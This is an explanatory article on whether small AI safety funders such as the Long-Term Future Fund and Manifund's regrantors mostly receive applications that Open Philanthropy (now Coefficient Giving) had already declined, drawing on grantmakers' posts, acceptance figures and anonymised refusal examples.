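# Adverse selection among applicants to small AI safety funders

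## Which funders are involved, and what does adverse selection mean here?

Adverse selection occurs when someone chooses from a pool whose better members have already gone elsewhere, and can't fully tell the remaining ones apart. The worry is that this affects small funders in AI safety, the field of research, policy work and training that aims to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The field's largest funder by far is the foundation Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Several smaller funders make grants of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars, often to individuals or very new organisations. Many of their applicants may have already been rejected by a larger funder. If those rejections were well founded, the small funders are choosing from a weaker, and possibly riskier, pool than they think.

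### From used cars to grants

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection with used cars. An owner learns from using a car whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, and the average quality of the cars on offer drops. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, which is worth at most 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

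In grantmaking, the applicant is like the seller and the funder is like the buyer. The funder cannot see how good the project is or why it still needs money. The applicant can answer part of this, since they know where else they applied and what came of their last grant. But they may know no more than anyone else about how good the project is, and may sincerely overestimate it. Sometimes the person who knows most is a grantmaker at another organisation who read the same proposal months ago, asked around and decided against it.

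Funders also can't lower the price to allow for suspected low quality, as the buyer of a possible lemon can, because offering half the budget to a project that seems weak gains them little. They have to investigate harder, raise their funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which they will make a grant) or decline.

Bank lending is therefore a closer parallel than used cars. Shaffer notes in *The Winner's Curse in Banking* that loan applicants rejected by one bank can apply at another, which systematically worsens the pool that all banks face. The paper claims to provide the first empirical evidence of this effect.

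Adverse selection, as defined here, requires both a poor pool of applicants and a second funder that can't judge them perfectly. If it could, a poor pool would only add to its reading time. The definition doesn't require the first funder to have rejected anyone. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research, so it may fund a strong team before that team applies to another funder.

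Linch Zhang evaluated applications for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small funder that closed in August 2026. The LTFF was "longtermist", meaning concerned with the very long-run future, which for the fund had come to mean mostly AI. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch 2023) gives four possible explanations for why a project reaches a new funder without funding: other funders may never have looked at it, or may have rejected it for bad reasons, for reasons unrelated to the new funder's interests, or for good reasons. Only a rejection for good reasons should worry the new funder, and Linch thought that a new grantmaker would have a hard time telling which explanation applied. In most of Linch's examples, the LTFF was the earlier funder that had rejected the project. A small fund can therefore receive applications that other funders have rejected,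 and the projects it rejects can go on to apply elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "funder of last resort"

"Funder of last resort" can mean a funder that applicants turn to after others have declined them, or one that deliberately funds only projects nobody else will. The two are easy to confuse because both fund projects without other support, but they imply different things about the applicant pool.

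Manifund, an online funding platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", who award grants on their own judgment. In 2025 it advised them to prefer "local" grants, found through their own networks and unknown to Open Philanthropy, though it told them not to overthink this. Manifund's donors did not want to pay for things that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and regrantor, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship on these grounds. In a comment in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, he wrote that the existing system had missed the opportunity and that there was "not adverse selection in funding this".

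That reasoning works only if no other funder has already considered the project and declined it. Projects that everyone overlooked and projects that everyone declined both lack funding, so a funder that looks for neglected work will find many of each.

Sometimes a funder knows that an applicant has had trouble raising money elsewhere. Four regrantors gave a total of $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and two of them remarked that it struggled to get money from the usual funders. This is not adverse selection in the strict sense, because the regrantors could see the difficulty and weigh it.

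Some applicants go to a small funder first. The LTFF claimed that for much technical AI safety research it was the most obvious place to apply, and sometimes the only one people tried.

### The funders and their sizes

Most of the figures below come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund is one of the funders the bulletin covers, and many of the numbers are estimates. The 2025 regranting total comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

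| Funder | Dates | Grant size | How applicants reach it | Recent volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Open Philanthropy until November 2025 | $12,000 to $160m | Mostly its own research; some open calls | 232 grants, $409m in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Since 2019 | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Application for a fast "speculation grant", which also counts for the next main round | 88 grants, $34m in 2025; 115 grants, $63m in the 2026 main round |
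| Manifund regranting | Since 2023 | Usually $5,000 to $50,000 | Public proposal, or a regrantor makes the approach | 13 regrantors, $2m in 2025 |
| LTFF | 2017 to August 2026 | Typically $10,000 to $150,000 | Open form, latterly at any time | 20 grants, $1.2m in 2025 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Since August 2026 | Typically $10,000 to $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | Open form at any time | No public grants by 1 November 2026 |

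Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8m. Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants by mid-2026, totalling $5.1m, or roughly $15,000 each. Many proposals that reach regrantors are too small for Coefficient Giving's usual grantmaking, whatever their merits.

Coefficient Giving has recently moved further away from making small grants to individuals. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants. That month Coefficient Giving also opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200m.

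The SFF organises grant rounds in which evaluators rank one pool of applications and an algorithm divides the donors' money. Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor, is its main donor. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz joined him and took on $29.0m of the $63.1m that the main round recommended. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, so the SFF is no longer a wholly separate source of money. But the SFF uses different evaluators, so its decision can still be a second opinion on a project that Coefficient Giving declined.

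Manifund's regrantors have the loosest arrangement. One person can approve a grant alone, and although Manifund keeps a veto, it says it will defer strongly to the regrantor. The programme's future size is not settled. Manifund's 2026 appeal asked for $2m to repeat the previous year's programme and $5m for a larger one, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* still made the proposed $50,000 pots conditional on raising the $2m.

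Small funders sometimes back a project before large ones do. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received $160m from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund uses this example to raise money and chose its best case, so it doesn't show how regrants usually turn out.

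### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) belonged to EA Funds, a set of charitable funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Part-time managers with other jobs ran the fund for most of its existence. The best figures on its applications come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its former chair Asya Bergal (abergal, 2023).

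| Period | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate | Total granted | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | about $1.3m | about $38,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | about $9.1m | about $35,000 |

The success rates are calculated from Bergal's counts and are slightly rough, because some grants in a period may be for applications from the period before. Applications rose about fourfold, and the share that succeeded nearly doubled. This doesn't show that the pool improved, because the fund also gave away seven times as much money, and a fund with more to spend can accept more of the same pool. The counts also don't separate applicants who had already been rejected elsewhere from those who had applied nowhere else.

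During Bergal's time at the LTFF, the fund replaced three fixed rounds a year with an open application form. She guessed that this brought in good opportunities that funders with narrower remits or fixed deadlines never had access to. If so, part of the fund's growth came from applications that other funders hadn't already screened. She also reported that the LTFF received more applications because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth had supported a large grant programme. The closure of a large funder should counteract adverse selection, because strong projects it would have funded apply elsewhere.

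The LTFF shrank well before it closed. Manifund counted 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 and only 20 in 2025. The fund's managers stepped back in August 2026. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead gave three reasons, noting that colleagues might not share all of them. The managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them, and full-time grantmaking seemed a poor way to develop a deep understanding of the field. The grants that most excited the lead, such as those to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy, also often carried legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund.

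The announcement also said that few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, but that by 2026 other grantmakers had set up high-volume programmes to fund technical research, career changes, policy and the training of newcomers. Manifund's figures show that BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, nearly all of them that year, compared with a little over 820 in the LTFF's entire history. In September, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50m over three to seven years to another new fund. A smaller venture, grantmaking.ai, gave a total of $1m to 33 of 581 applications, or under 6%.

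The effect on selection has to be inferred, because nobody has published the histories of these applications. An applicant in 2026 has had many more chances to be funded or refused before reaching any particular fund, so adverse selection among the small funders themselves probably matters more than it did when the LTFF was almost the only fund in this niche.

About $3.7m remained in the LTFF. The managers set aside roughly $2.8m for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a shared funding platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had announced in July. The other $0.9m or so went to seed the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched at the same time under a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. Where applicants had agreed to sharing, staff copied nearly all LTFF applications into Lightcone Commons. They may also pass promising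 ones to Lundin's team, even if they have decided not to fund the project themselves. The new fund should then know about the refusal from the start.

By 1 November, neither Lightcone Commons nor the Transformative AI Fund had published a list of grants. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $45m in its first round, and at least one recipient had announced an award. The Transformative AI Fund had promised to publish its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

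### One applicant, two funders

Suppose Dagny, a software engineer, wants $80,000 to run an evening course in AI safety for working programmers. In spring she applies to Coefficient Giving's open call for training programmes, which promises a decision within three months. In autumn she applies to the Transformative AI Fund.

Selection can begin before a course organiser applies for any funding. If she thinks her course is too small for a large foundation and skips its spring application, the small fund she applies to in autumn receives a proposal that nobody has judged. If she does apply to the foundation and its staff like the plan, they fund it, and she never enters the autumn pool. If a hundred organisers like her applied, the foundation would fund the most convincing ones. How much worse the remaining applicants are depends on how well the staff can tell a good course from a bad one.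 If their choices were close to random, the remaining applicants would be about as good as the original hundred.

If they decline, Dagny may give up and take an ordinary job, as EA Funds warns that people do when money does not come in time. Applicants with the best alternatives have the most reason to leave, so fewer able ones may remain. But those who keep applying may do so because they know something good about their project that the first funder missed. Dagny may also spend the summer fixing the weak parts of her plan, in which case the refusal applied to an earlier version.

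A reviewer reads Dagny's application for course funding after Coefficient Giving has declined to fund her. Coefficient Giving may have declined because it had other priorities at the time, because the syllabus was thin, or because a former colleague reported that she had abandoned her last course halfway through. Linch observed that new funders often do not think to ask about earlier refusals, and that applicants do not always mention them. If neither Dagny nor the reviewer raises the refusal, the reviewer sees a plausible course, a budget of $80,000 and no funding so far, whatever the reason for it.

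## Do small funders mostly see applications that Open Philanthropy has declined?

Open Philanthropy had probably not declined most of the applications that the LTFF received in 2023, the only fund and year for which anyone seems to have offered an estimate. No small funder in AI safety appears to have published the share of its applicants that Open Philanthropy had declined. The LTFF published how many applications it received, how many it funded and how long it took to reply, and its managers once tallied how applicants had heard of the fund. None of these figures distinguishes applicants who had been refused elsewhere from those who had never applied elsewhere.

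A project that reaches a small funder without money from Open Philanthropy may be in one of four positions:

- Open Philanthropy considered an application for it and said no.
- Nobody ever applied to Open Philanthropy for it.
- The applicant asked several funders at once and is still waiting for some of the answers.
- Open Philanthropy would not or could not fund work of that kind, however good the project.

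Some projects fit two of these descriptions, since an applicant may learn that their work is out of scope only by being turned down. Application records would also miss some refusals. Open Philanthropy found most of its grantees through its own research, so its staff could look at a team, decide against it and never tell anyone.

Outsiders usually can't tell these positions apart. One Manifund regrantor gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark. Epoch already had large grants from Open Philanthropy and the SFF, but no other money for this project. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) reviewed the grant for Manifund and wondered whether Epoch's leaders and earlier funders thought less of the benchmark than of Epoch's other work. It is equally possible that Epoch had never asked those funders to pay for it.

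### An estimate of 10%

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, 2023), a reader asked how many of the best projects the LTFF couldn't afford to fund had also applied to Open Philanthropy. Bergal replied that she had seen some overlap between the LTFF's higher-rated applicants and Open Philanthropy's applicants, which she estimated at around 10%. She was speaking for herself and gave no count, but she was unusually well placed to compare the two pools because she chaired the LTFF while working as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy.

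Her figure counts everyone who had applied to both funders, including people Open Philanthropy had accepted or not yet answered, so the share it had formally declined can't be higher than that figure and is probably lower. However, the estimate leaves out the LTFF's lower-rated applicants, who may have been a large part of the pool.

As a rough calculation, suppose that "higher-rated" means the 263 applications, out of 878, that the LTFF funded in the year to March 2023, and that Open Philanthropy had declined all of the 26 or so that overlapped. For declined applicants to make up more than half of the whole pool, Open Philanthropy would also have had to decline at least 414 of the other 615, or about 67%. The rate should be somewhat lower among strong applicants, because Open Philanthropy would have funded some of them, and those would have had less need of the LTFF. But a gap between 10%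 and 67% is hard to believe, especially as Open Philanthropy then had no open call for much of the work these people wanted to do.

The overlap near the top of the list matters most for adverse selection, because a declined project does the LTFF little harm unless it looks good enough to fund. On the assumptions above, at most 26 of a year's grants went to projects that Open Philanthropy had formally declined. At the LTFF's average grant of about $35,000, that is $0.9m out of $9.1m.

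### Why many applicants had never asked Open Philanthropy

To explain her estimate, Bergal guessed that the LTFF's best unfunded opportunities were mostly in object-level AI safety work, meaning research on the problem itself rather than recruiting or supporting researchers. Open Philanthropy had no open applications for such work at the time, though it still funded individuals and research groups that it found in other ways.

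Open Philanthropy was also short of staff. According to Bergal, only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants, and many of its grantmakers had more work than they could manage. She therefore "wouldn't make strong inferences" that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

Another LTFF manager in the same thread thought that if most LTFF grantees did apply to Open Philanthropy, they would either wait many months or quickly hear that it had no time to evaluate them and that they should try funders like the LTFF. The manager later added that Open Philanthropy might fund a few and reject the rest. The LTFF was making about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. The manager guessed that Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community building made 350 to 450 with seven or eight, and so had little room for the LTFF's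 load. This manager disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions, which may have biased the guess, but Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also described a shortage of staff.

The LTFF, by contrast, accepted applications for almost anything. In her reflections on chairing it, Bergal called it the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker. She added that reading applications from the open form had helped her understand what there might be to fund, which was useful for her job at Open Philanthropy. She would have learned much less from them if Open Philanthropy had already reviewed most of those projects.

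Open Philanthropy's own staff said something similar. In August 2023 it offered to give the LTFF and a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, two dollars for every dollar donated to them. In *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023), which announced the match, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy wrote that the two funds had supported projects that "we often thought seemed valuable but didn't encounter ourselves". Her statement is useful because Open Philanthropy is the funder that would have declined the applications. But it covers only projects that the funds chose to support, and "often" is vague. Zabel also had ties to both funds, since she supervised their chairs at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of a charity that housed them.

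All of these statements date from August and September 2023, when the LTFF was short of money and appealing for donations, so the people involved had little reason to volunteer that other funders had rejected many of the applicants. Still, the lack of an open call is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the applicants.

The LTFF's managers also looked at how roughly 200 applicants had heard of the fund. Between 50% and 60% came through the effective altruism community: its online forum, local groups, events and personal connections. Another 10% to 15% came through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Their breakdown has no category for people sent by another funder. This is weak evidence about whether applicants had tried Open Philanthropy first, because someone who heard of the LTFF from a friend may well have heard of Open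 Philanthropy from the same friend. The MATS participants provide better evidence. Many of them applied in 2023 for money to continue research they had begun on the programme, so much of what they proposed was too new to have been refused many times.

### Parallel applications and work outside Open Philanthropy's scope

Nobody has counted how many people apply to several funders at once, but LTFF applicants had good reason to do so. The LTFF often failed to answer urgent requests in time, and in 2023 Bergal changed its application form to encourage anyone with a deadline to apply to other funders as well. That year Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, also started Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme meant to give faster answers. Linch had the impression that it shared evaluators and a number of applicants with the LTFF. One funder may decline an applicant while another is still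 deciding, so whether that applicant counts as "declined" depends on when the count is made.

Small funders can also receive projects that another funder liked but did not fund. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists 27 LTFF grants from spring 2021 and two more, worth $120,000 together, that the LTFF had referred to private funders. In 2023 the LTFF was trying to pass on applications that it would have funded a year earlier.

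Some organisations can't take Open Philanthropy's money. Adam Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French organisation working on AI risk management. He told Manifund that SaferAI couldn't accept money from Open Philanthropy, which left it few other sources. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, received $37,000 from two regrantors. One of them, Joel Becker, thought philanthropists were scared to fund work on China, partly because of politics and a lack of expertise. Richardson saw the ChinaTalk grant as filling a funding gap. Becker was describing philanthropists in general, so it's unclear whether ChinaTalk had approached Open Philanthropy.

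A project can also be too small for large funders. When EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. This probably explains a good part of the new fund's applicant pool. It explains less about somewhat larger requests, because Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research was open to grants from about $50,000. Grants of that size are also within the LTFF's usual range and the range its successor plans.

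### Projects that a small funder backed first

Manifund has publicised at least two projects that small funders supported first and larger funders took up afterwards. There should be few such projects if small funders mostly saw applications that Open Philanthropy had declined.

One is Timaeus, the research group that four regrantors helped to start in 2023. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored its founder Jesse Hoogland at MATS and knew more about him than an application would show. The SFF later gave the group $500,000. Hoogland told Richardson that the regrants were the group's first research funding, let it start months earlier and probably helped it win the SFF money. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have raised the money anyway. The regrants could have been its first funding even if other funders had already turned it down, and Richardson does not say whether any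 had.

The order of events is clearer in the other case. In 2024 Gavin Leech, a researcher, wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. Two regrantors, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, gave $9,000 between them. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then came across the project in a forum post by Manifund, and Open Philanthropy added $5,000. Other donors gave $12,000. Open Philanthropy didn't know about the project before the regrants, so it hadn't declined it.

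Accounts of the money differ. Manifund, in a 2026 appeal to self-funded regrantors, described an $8,000 regrant from Nanda, after which Coefficient Giving funded "the rest". Richardson, whose figures are more detailed and date from closer to the event, put Open Philanthropy's share at $5,000 of $26,000, or about a fifth. Richardson also reported that Open Philanthropy chose not to fund a more expensive version with a polished report for policymakers. Sorting projects into groups can therefore mislead, since Open Philanthropy had not seen this small project in, say, the autumn, and a few weeks later funded part of it and declined part.

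Manifund picked these cases, so they can't show how common the pattern is. They do show that a regrantor can approach someone directly, such as a former student, instead of choosing from a pool of applicants. This is one reason regrantors may see fewer declined projects than a fund with an open form.

### Evidence for the worry

Linch gave the most direct statement on the other side. He thought there was a "decently high likelihood" that other grantmakers had already evaluated and rejected a project if it was known through the usual effective altruism channels and existing funders hadn't funded it. He made an exception for projects heard of through very private networks, which are less likely to have applied anywhere. He was warning new grantmakers and rich donors, and the earlier funder he had in mind was often the LTFF, so the warning may apply better to a donor who started giving in 2023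 than to the LTFF. It also doesn't show how often Open Philanthropy was the funder that declined.

The LTFF did receive some applications that other funders had already rejected. In one of Linch's anonymised examples, another longtermist funder had rejected the applicant and, when Linch asked, described serious problems with the project lead's competence. In the question thread, an LTFF manager mentioned sometimes asking Open Philanthropy about projects it had rejected in fields it knew well, such as biosecurity. Neither remark suggests that most applications had been rejected elsewhere, and no grantmaker at a small fund appears to have said so publicly.

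The Future Fund, a larger FTX-backed programme that collapsed in 2022, does seem to have had this problem. It tried to give away a great deal of money quickly, and Linch thought its supply of projects was somewhat limited to what Open Philanthropy hadn't picked up. He thought this was much less of a problem at the LTFF's scale. This is plausible because a fund making large grants competes for the same established organisations that Open Philanthropy follows closely, while Open Philanthropy may never consider a $30,000 grant to an unknown researcher. If Linch was right, a small fund that grows and starts making bigger grants should expect more adverse selection.

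Manifund (2025) also told its regrantors that there were "plenty of cases" in which Open Philanthropy saw an opportunity but couldn't fund it, for instance because of the risk to its reputation, and others in which it lacked information or was wrong. Manifund meant this as encouragement, but it implies that regrantors were meeting a fair number of projects that Open Philanthropy had looked at and not funded, rather than merely failed to notice.

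The LTFF's own rules may also have made its applicant pool worse. Open Philanthropy was one of the LTFF's donors and didn't want to fund an organisation both directly and through the LTFF. An LTFF manager explained that the fund had therefore cut back on evaluating organisations, though not individuals, that already had Open Philanthropy grants. Brian Wang, a commenter on the 2023 update, understood that Open Philanthropy's grantees were ineligible by default.

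Suppose 20 organisations apply to Open Philanthropy and it funds eight. If the LTFF then excludes those eight, it will see only organisations from that group that Open Philanthropy has declined. This can happen even if most of the LTFF's other applicants never applied to Open Philanthropy. It therefore matters a lot to a reviewer whether an application comes from an organisation that would normally have applied to Open Philanthropy first.

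### What the open calls of 2025 and 2026 changed

Bergal's estimate rests partly on technical researchers having nowhere to apply at Open Philanthropy in 2023. That changed in early 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40m over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5m. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It called the request partly an experiment to gauge demand, and asked people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

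This made it very easy to get a refusal. An independent researcher who would have gone straight to the LTFF in 2023 could now write 300 words, be declined and turn to a small funder two weeks later. The share of technical applicants whom Open Philanthropy has already declined has therefore probably risen since Bergal's estimate, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many expressions of interest it turned down. Some researchers would still have skipped the call. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work and for new attempts at aligning superintelligent systems, and advised people with a choice of topics to avoid both, so small funders may see more of that work from people who never applied there.

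The call closed in April 2025, with a grace period until July. Coefficient Giving's technical team still handles unsolicited proposals and was preparing part of a future call, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's description of a placement with the team.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work had different terms. It said that projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally get their money from other funders, but that applicants could still apply if those funders had rejected them. Applicants who followed this advice reversed the usual order by going to a small fund first, so any adverse selection among them fell on Coefficient Giving. The number who did so is unpublished. Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves, and it hadn't decided when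 to open another.

A third call for proposals, on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, closed on 7 February 2026. Later that month, according to its *Request for Proposals* for that work, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably fund fewer of the proposals than planned. Some rejected applicants may now turn to the Transformative AI Fund, which lists forecasting among the fields it supports. Their rejections would be at least partly due to Coefficient Giving's change of plan.

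Other routes stayed open longer. In March 2026 UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) was still inviting its researchers to apply to Coefficient Giving for capacity building, which includes bringing new people into the field. The mix of applicants to a small fund now probably depends on the subject and the month. For example, a course organiser could have applied to Coefficient Giving in spring 2026, but a governance researcher who had a new idea that February would have just missed the earlier call.

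### How to get a number

A small fund and Coefficient Giving could settle most of this question by comparing their records. The fund would take a random sample of its applications from one period and give the names of the applicants and projects to one person at Coefficient Giving. For each project, that person would note whether the foundation had received an application for the same work, when it arrived, and what happened to it, as well as whether staff had considered the project without an application. Someone would have to check the matches by hand, since people rename projects and change their plans between applications.

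The dates of Open Philanthropy's refusals matter, because a refusal that came after the small fund's decision is not evidence about the pool it was choosing from. The fund should also give separate figures for all its applicants and for the ones it funded. Otherwise, overlap among applications it quickly rejected could obscure how much overlap there was among the projects it funded.

A sample of 200 applications would easily be enough to tell whether Open Philanthropy had declined 10% of the pool or half of it, since the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points either way. The LTFF used to receive that many applications in about three months.

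Most of the data needed to answer this question already exists. Much of the LTFF's old applicant pool is now in one place, Lightcone Commons. According to a commenter on Linch's post, the LTFF's form also asked whether people had applied to Open Philanthropy. Counting the answers would give a first figure without matching records, though it would be less reliable than matching because applicants may leave out a refusal. The Transformative AI Fund could start recording this from its first application. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by cause area and size, and it could add one line giving the share of applicants Coefficient Giving had previously refused.

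## Why do funders decline AI safety projects, and which refusals reflect on quality?

Funders sometimes decline good projects because they have run out of money, have nobody who can judge the work, or depend on a donor who doesn't want to support it. A refusal reflects on quality only if the funder examined the project and thought poorly of the plan, the people or the likely effects. So even an exact count of earlier refusals wouldn't show how weak a small fund's applicants are.

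Niki Kotsenko, commenting on Linch's post about adverse selection, wrote that an earlier refusal would be a very strong reason to say no if funders refused only because the applicant was bad, and no reason at all if they refused only because they had run out of money. Kotsenko put two other causes in between: a bad proposal, which the applicant has probably improved since, and a poor fit with the first funder, which might even count slightly in the applicant's favour at the next one. Kotsenko also asked what share of refusals each cause accounts for, but no funder seems to have published an answer.

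The table below uses a finer division. Its conclusions are inferences, not any funder's stated policy.

| Cause of the refusal | What a second funder should conclude |
|---|---|
| Weak proposal | The plan was poor when the first funder read it. Check what has changed. |
| Weak past results | The applicant may disappoint again. Ask what came of earlier grants. |
| Doubts about competence or integrity | The doubt applies to the applicant's other projects too. Find out what it rests on. |
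| Risk of harm | A bigger budget doesn't answer the objection. Settle it before paying. |
| Wrong scope | The refusal is not evidence about quality. |
| Lack of money | The project fell below one funder's bar at one time. It may be above another's. |
| Lack of staff time or expertise | Nobody finished judging the project. Treat it as new. |
| Legal difficulty | The first funder couldn't easily pay for this kind of work. Check whether the same law applies here. |
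| Donor's reputational limits | The project may be good. Ask whether the controversy could hurt anyone besides the donor. |

A second funder often can't find out which row applies. Linch and calebp (2023) acknowledged in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that the LTFF generally gave no feedback to rejected applicants, so even an honest applicant may not know why they were rejected.

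### Nine anonymised examples

Linch's post gives nine examples, most from his own work at the LTFF. He wrote that many of the projects later got money from other grantmakers or private donors, though he didn't say how many. He changed some details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. He also chose examples partly because they involved a risk of harm or were interesting, so they can't show how common each cause of refusal is.

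The LTFF had already paid for research by two of the applicants. One had produced no results, not even negative ones, and hadn't explained why. The other had produced results that the managers thought mediocre, and they preferred to spend scarce money elsewhere. Linch thought mediocre results might be the most common reason for refusal among his examples. A second funder could easily miss either problem, because an earlier LTFF grant looks like a recommendation. A commenter, Yellow, argued that someone who failed to deliver on one small grant should be free to try again with a different funder, as in other professions. That seems fair, but the new funder should at least know how the first grant went.

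Two more refusals came from doubts about competence. One applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that is rare in the field. Linch asked an acquaintance in the same general discipline, who thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour. The acquaintance didn't know the exact subfield, so another funder could reasonably get a second opinion. The other applicant was the project lead whose professional competence a different longtermist funder had questioned. This doubt was more serious because the work was in a sensitive field, where an incompetent person might do damage as well as waste money.

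Linch's clearest case of doubtful integrity began with rumours that another LTFF manager passed on. Linch investigated and found enough to decide against recommending a grant. As examples of doubtful integrity, he listed credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues and broken contracts. Such problems would affect almost anything the person did next, and a second funder is unlikely to find them in an application.

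The case of the academic who asked for money to pursue a line of research they described as new is harder to classify. None of the LTFF's managers knew the field, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that the work was common there. Yellow saw this as a subjective judgement that each funder should make for itself. Linch replied that it was a character issue. Familiar research might still be worth funding if the academic simply didn't know the literature, but if they knowingly exaggerated, a second funder would have to check everything else in the application too.

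The refusal that best fits "risk of harm" concerned a buzzword-filled application endorsed by a few community members. After reading it carefully, Linch and his colleagues couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. They might have reacted the same way to a badly written proposal for useful work, so a second funder could ask the applicant to explain the difference and drop the objection if the answer was good.

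In another case, Linch noticed what he called "yellow flags" in an applicant's history and started to investigate, but soon learned that another grantmaker had already funded the person, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He gave this as an example of how too much caution can have downsides or even do more harm than good. He could learn this only because someone else had funded the applicant, and when every funder declines an applicant over the same doubt, nobody finds out whether it was justified.

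In the remaining example, donors wrongly expected the LTFF to support certain projects, and Linch doesn't say why the fund had turned those projects down.

### The commonest reason depends on the funder's budget

According to Linch, the LTFF and other funders mostly reject projects because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. That judgement depends on both the project and what else the funder could buy, so the decision can change when the budget does.

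The Long-Term Future Fund explained in August 2023 how it decided which applications to fund. One manager scored each application from -5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the application if the average was above a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 by August. The same application, with an average of 2.3, would have been approved in October 2022 and declined the following spring.

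To show donors what their money would fund, Linch and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each budget would reach. They then combined real applications to create fictional ones.

| Budget for six months | Threshold | A fictional application that becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a PhD in machine learning to develop a new way of studying how AI models work internally |
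| $5m | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher |
| $7.5m | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD to change research direction after funded training that had brought no substantial results |
| $10m | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think particularly important |

Weak past results and a lack of money can together lead to a refusal, as with the $85,000 application. The managers would count the applicant's earlier disappointing results against them, but might still fund the application if they had enough money.

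Linch also described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who has some relevant experience and wants to do independent research that the managers don't find compelling. He thought the median application of this kind was just above the bar before November 2022 and slightly below it afterwards. A second funder that learned only of the refusal couldn't tell how close the applicant had been. Even the score might not help much, because the managers scored precisely only near the threshold and elsewhere mainly judged whether an application would pass.

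The fund made one exception to this dependence on budget, saying it would never support a project that it expected to do more harm than good, however much it raised. Having more money therefore gives another funder a reason to reconsider projects that the LTFF found too expensive, but not those it thought harmful.

### The shortage of 2023 and the near misses

The LTFF's threshold was higher in 2023 because it was short of money. Linch and calebp estimated that the fund should ideally spend $1m a month, or $6.2m over six months including its share of running costs. Without a special appeal, they expected about $700,000 in donations, which Open Philanthropy's matching would raise to $2.1m, about a third of what they wanted. They blamed the shortfall on the collapse of FTX, which had also left other organisations short and competing for donations, and guessed that poor returns on technology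 shares and cryptocurrencies had contributed.

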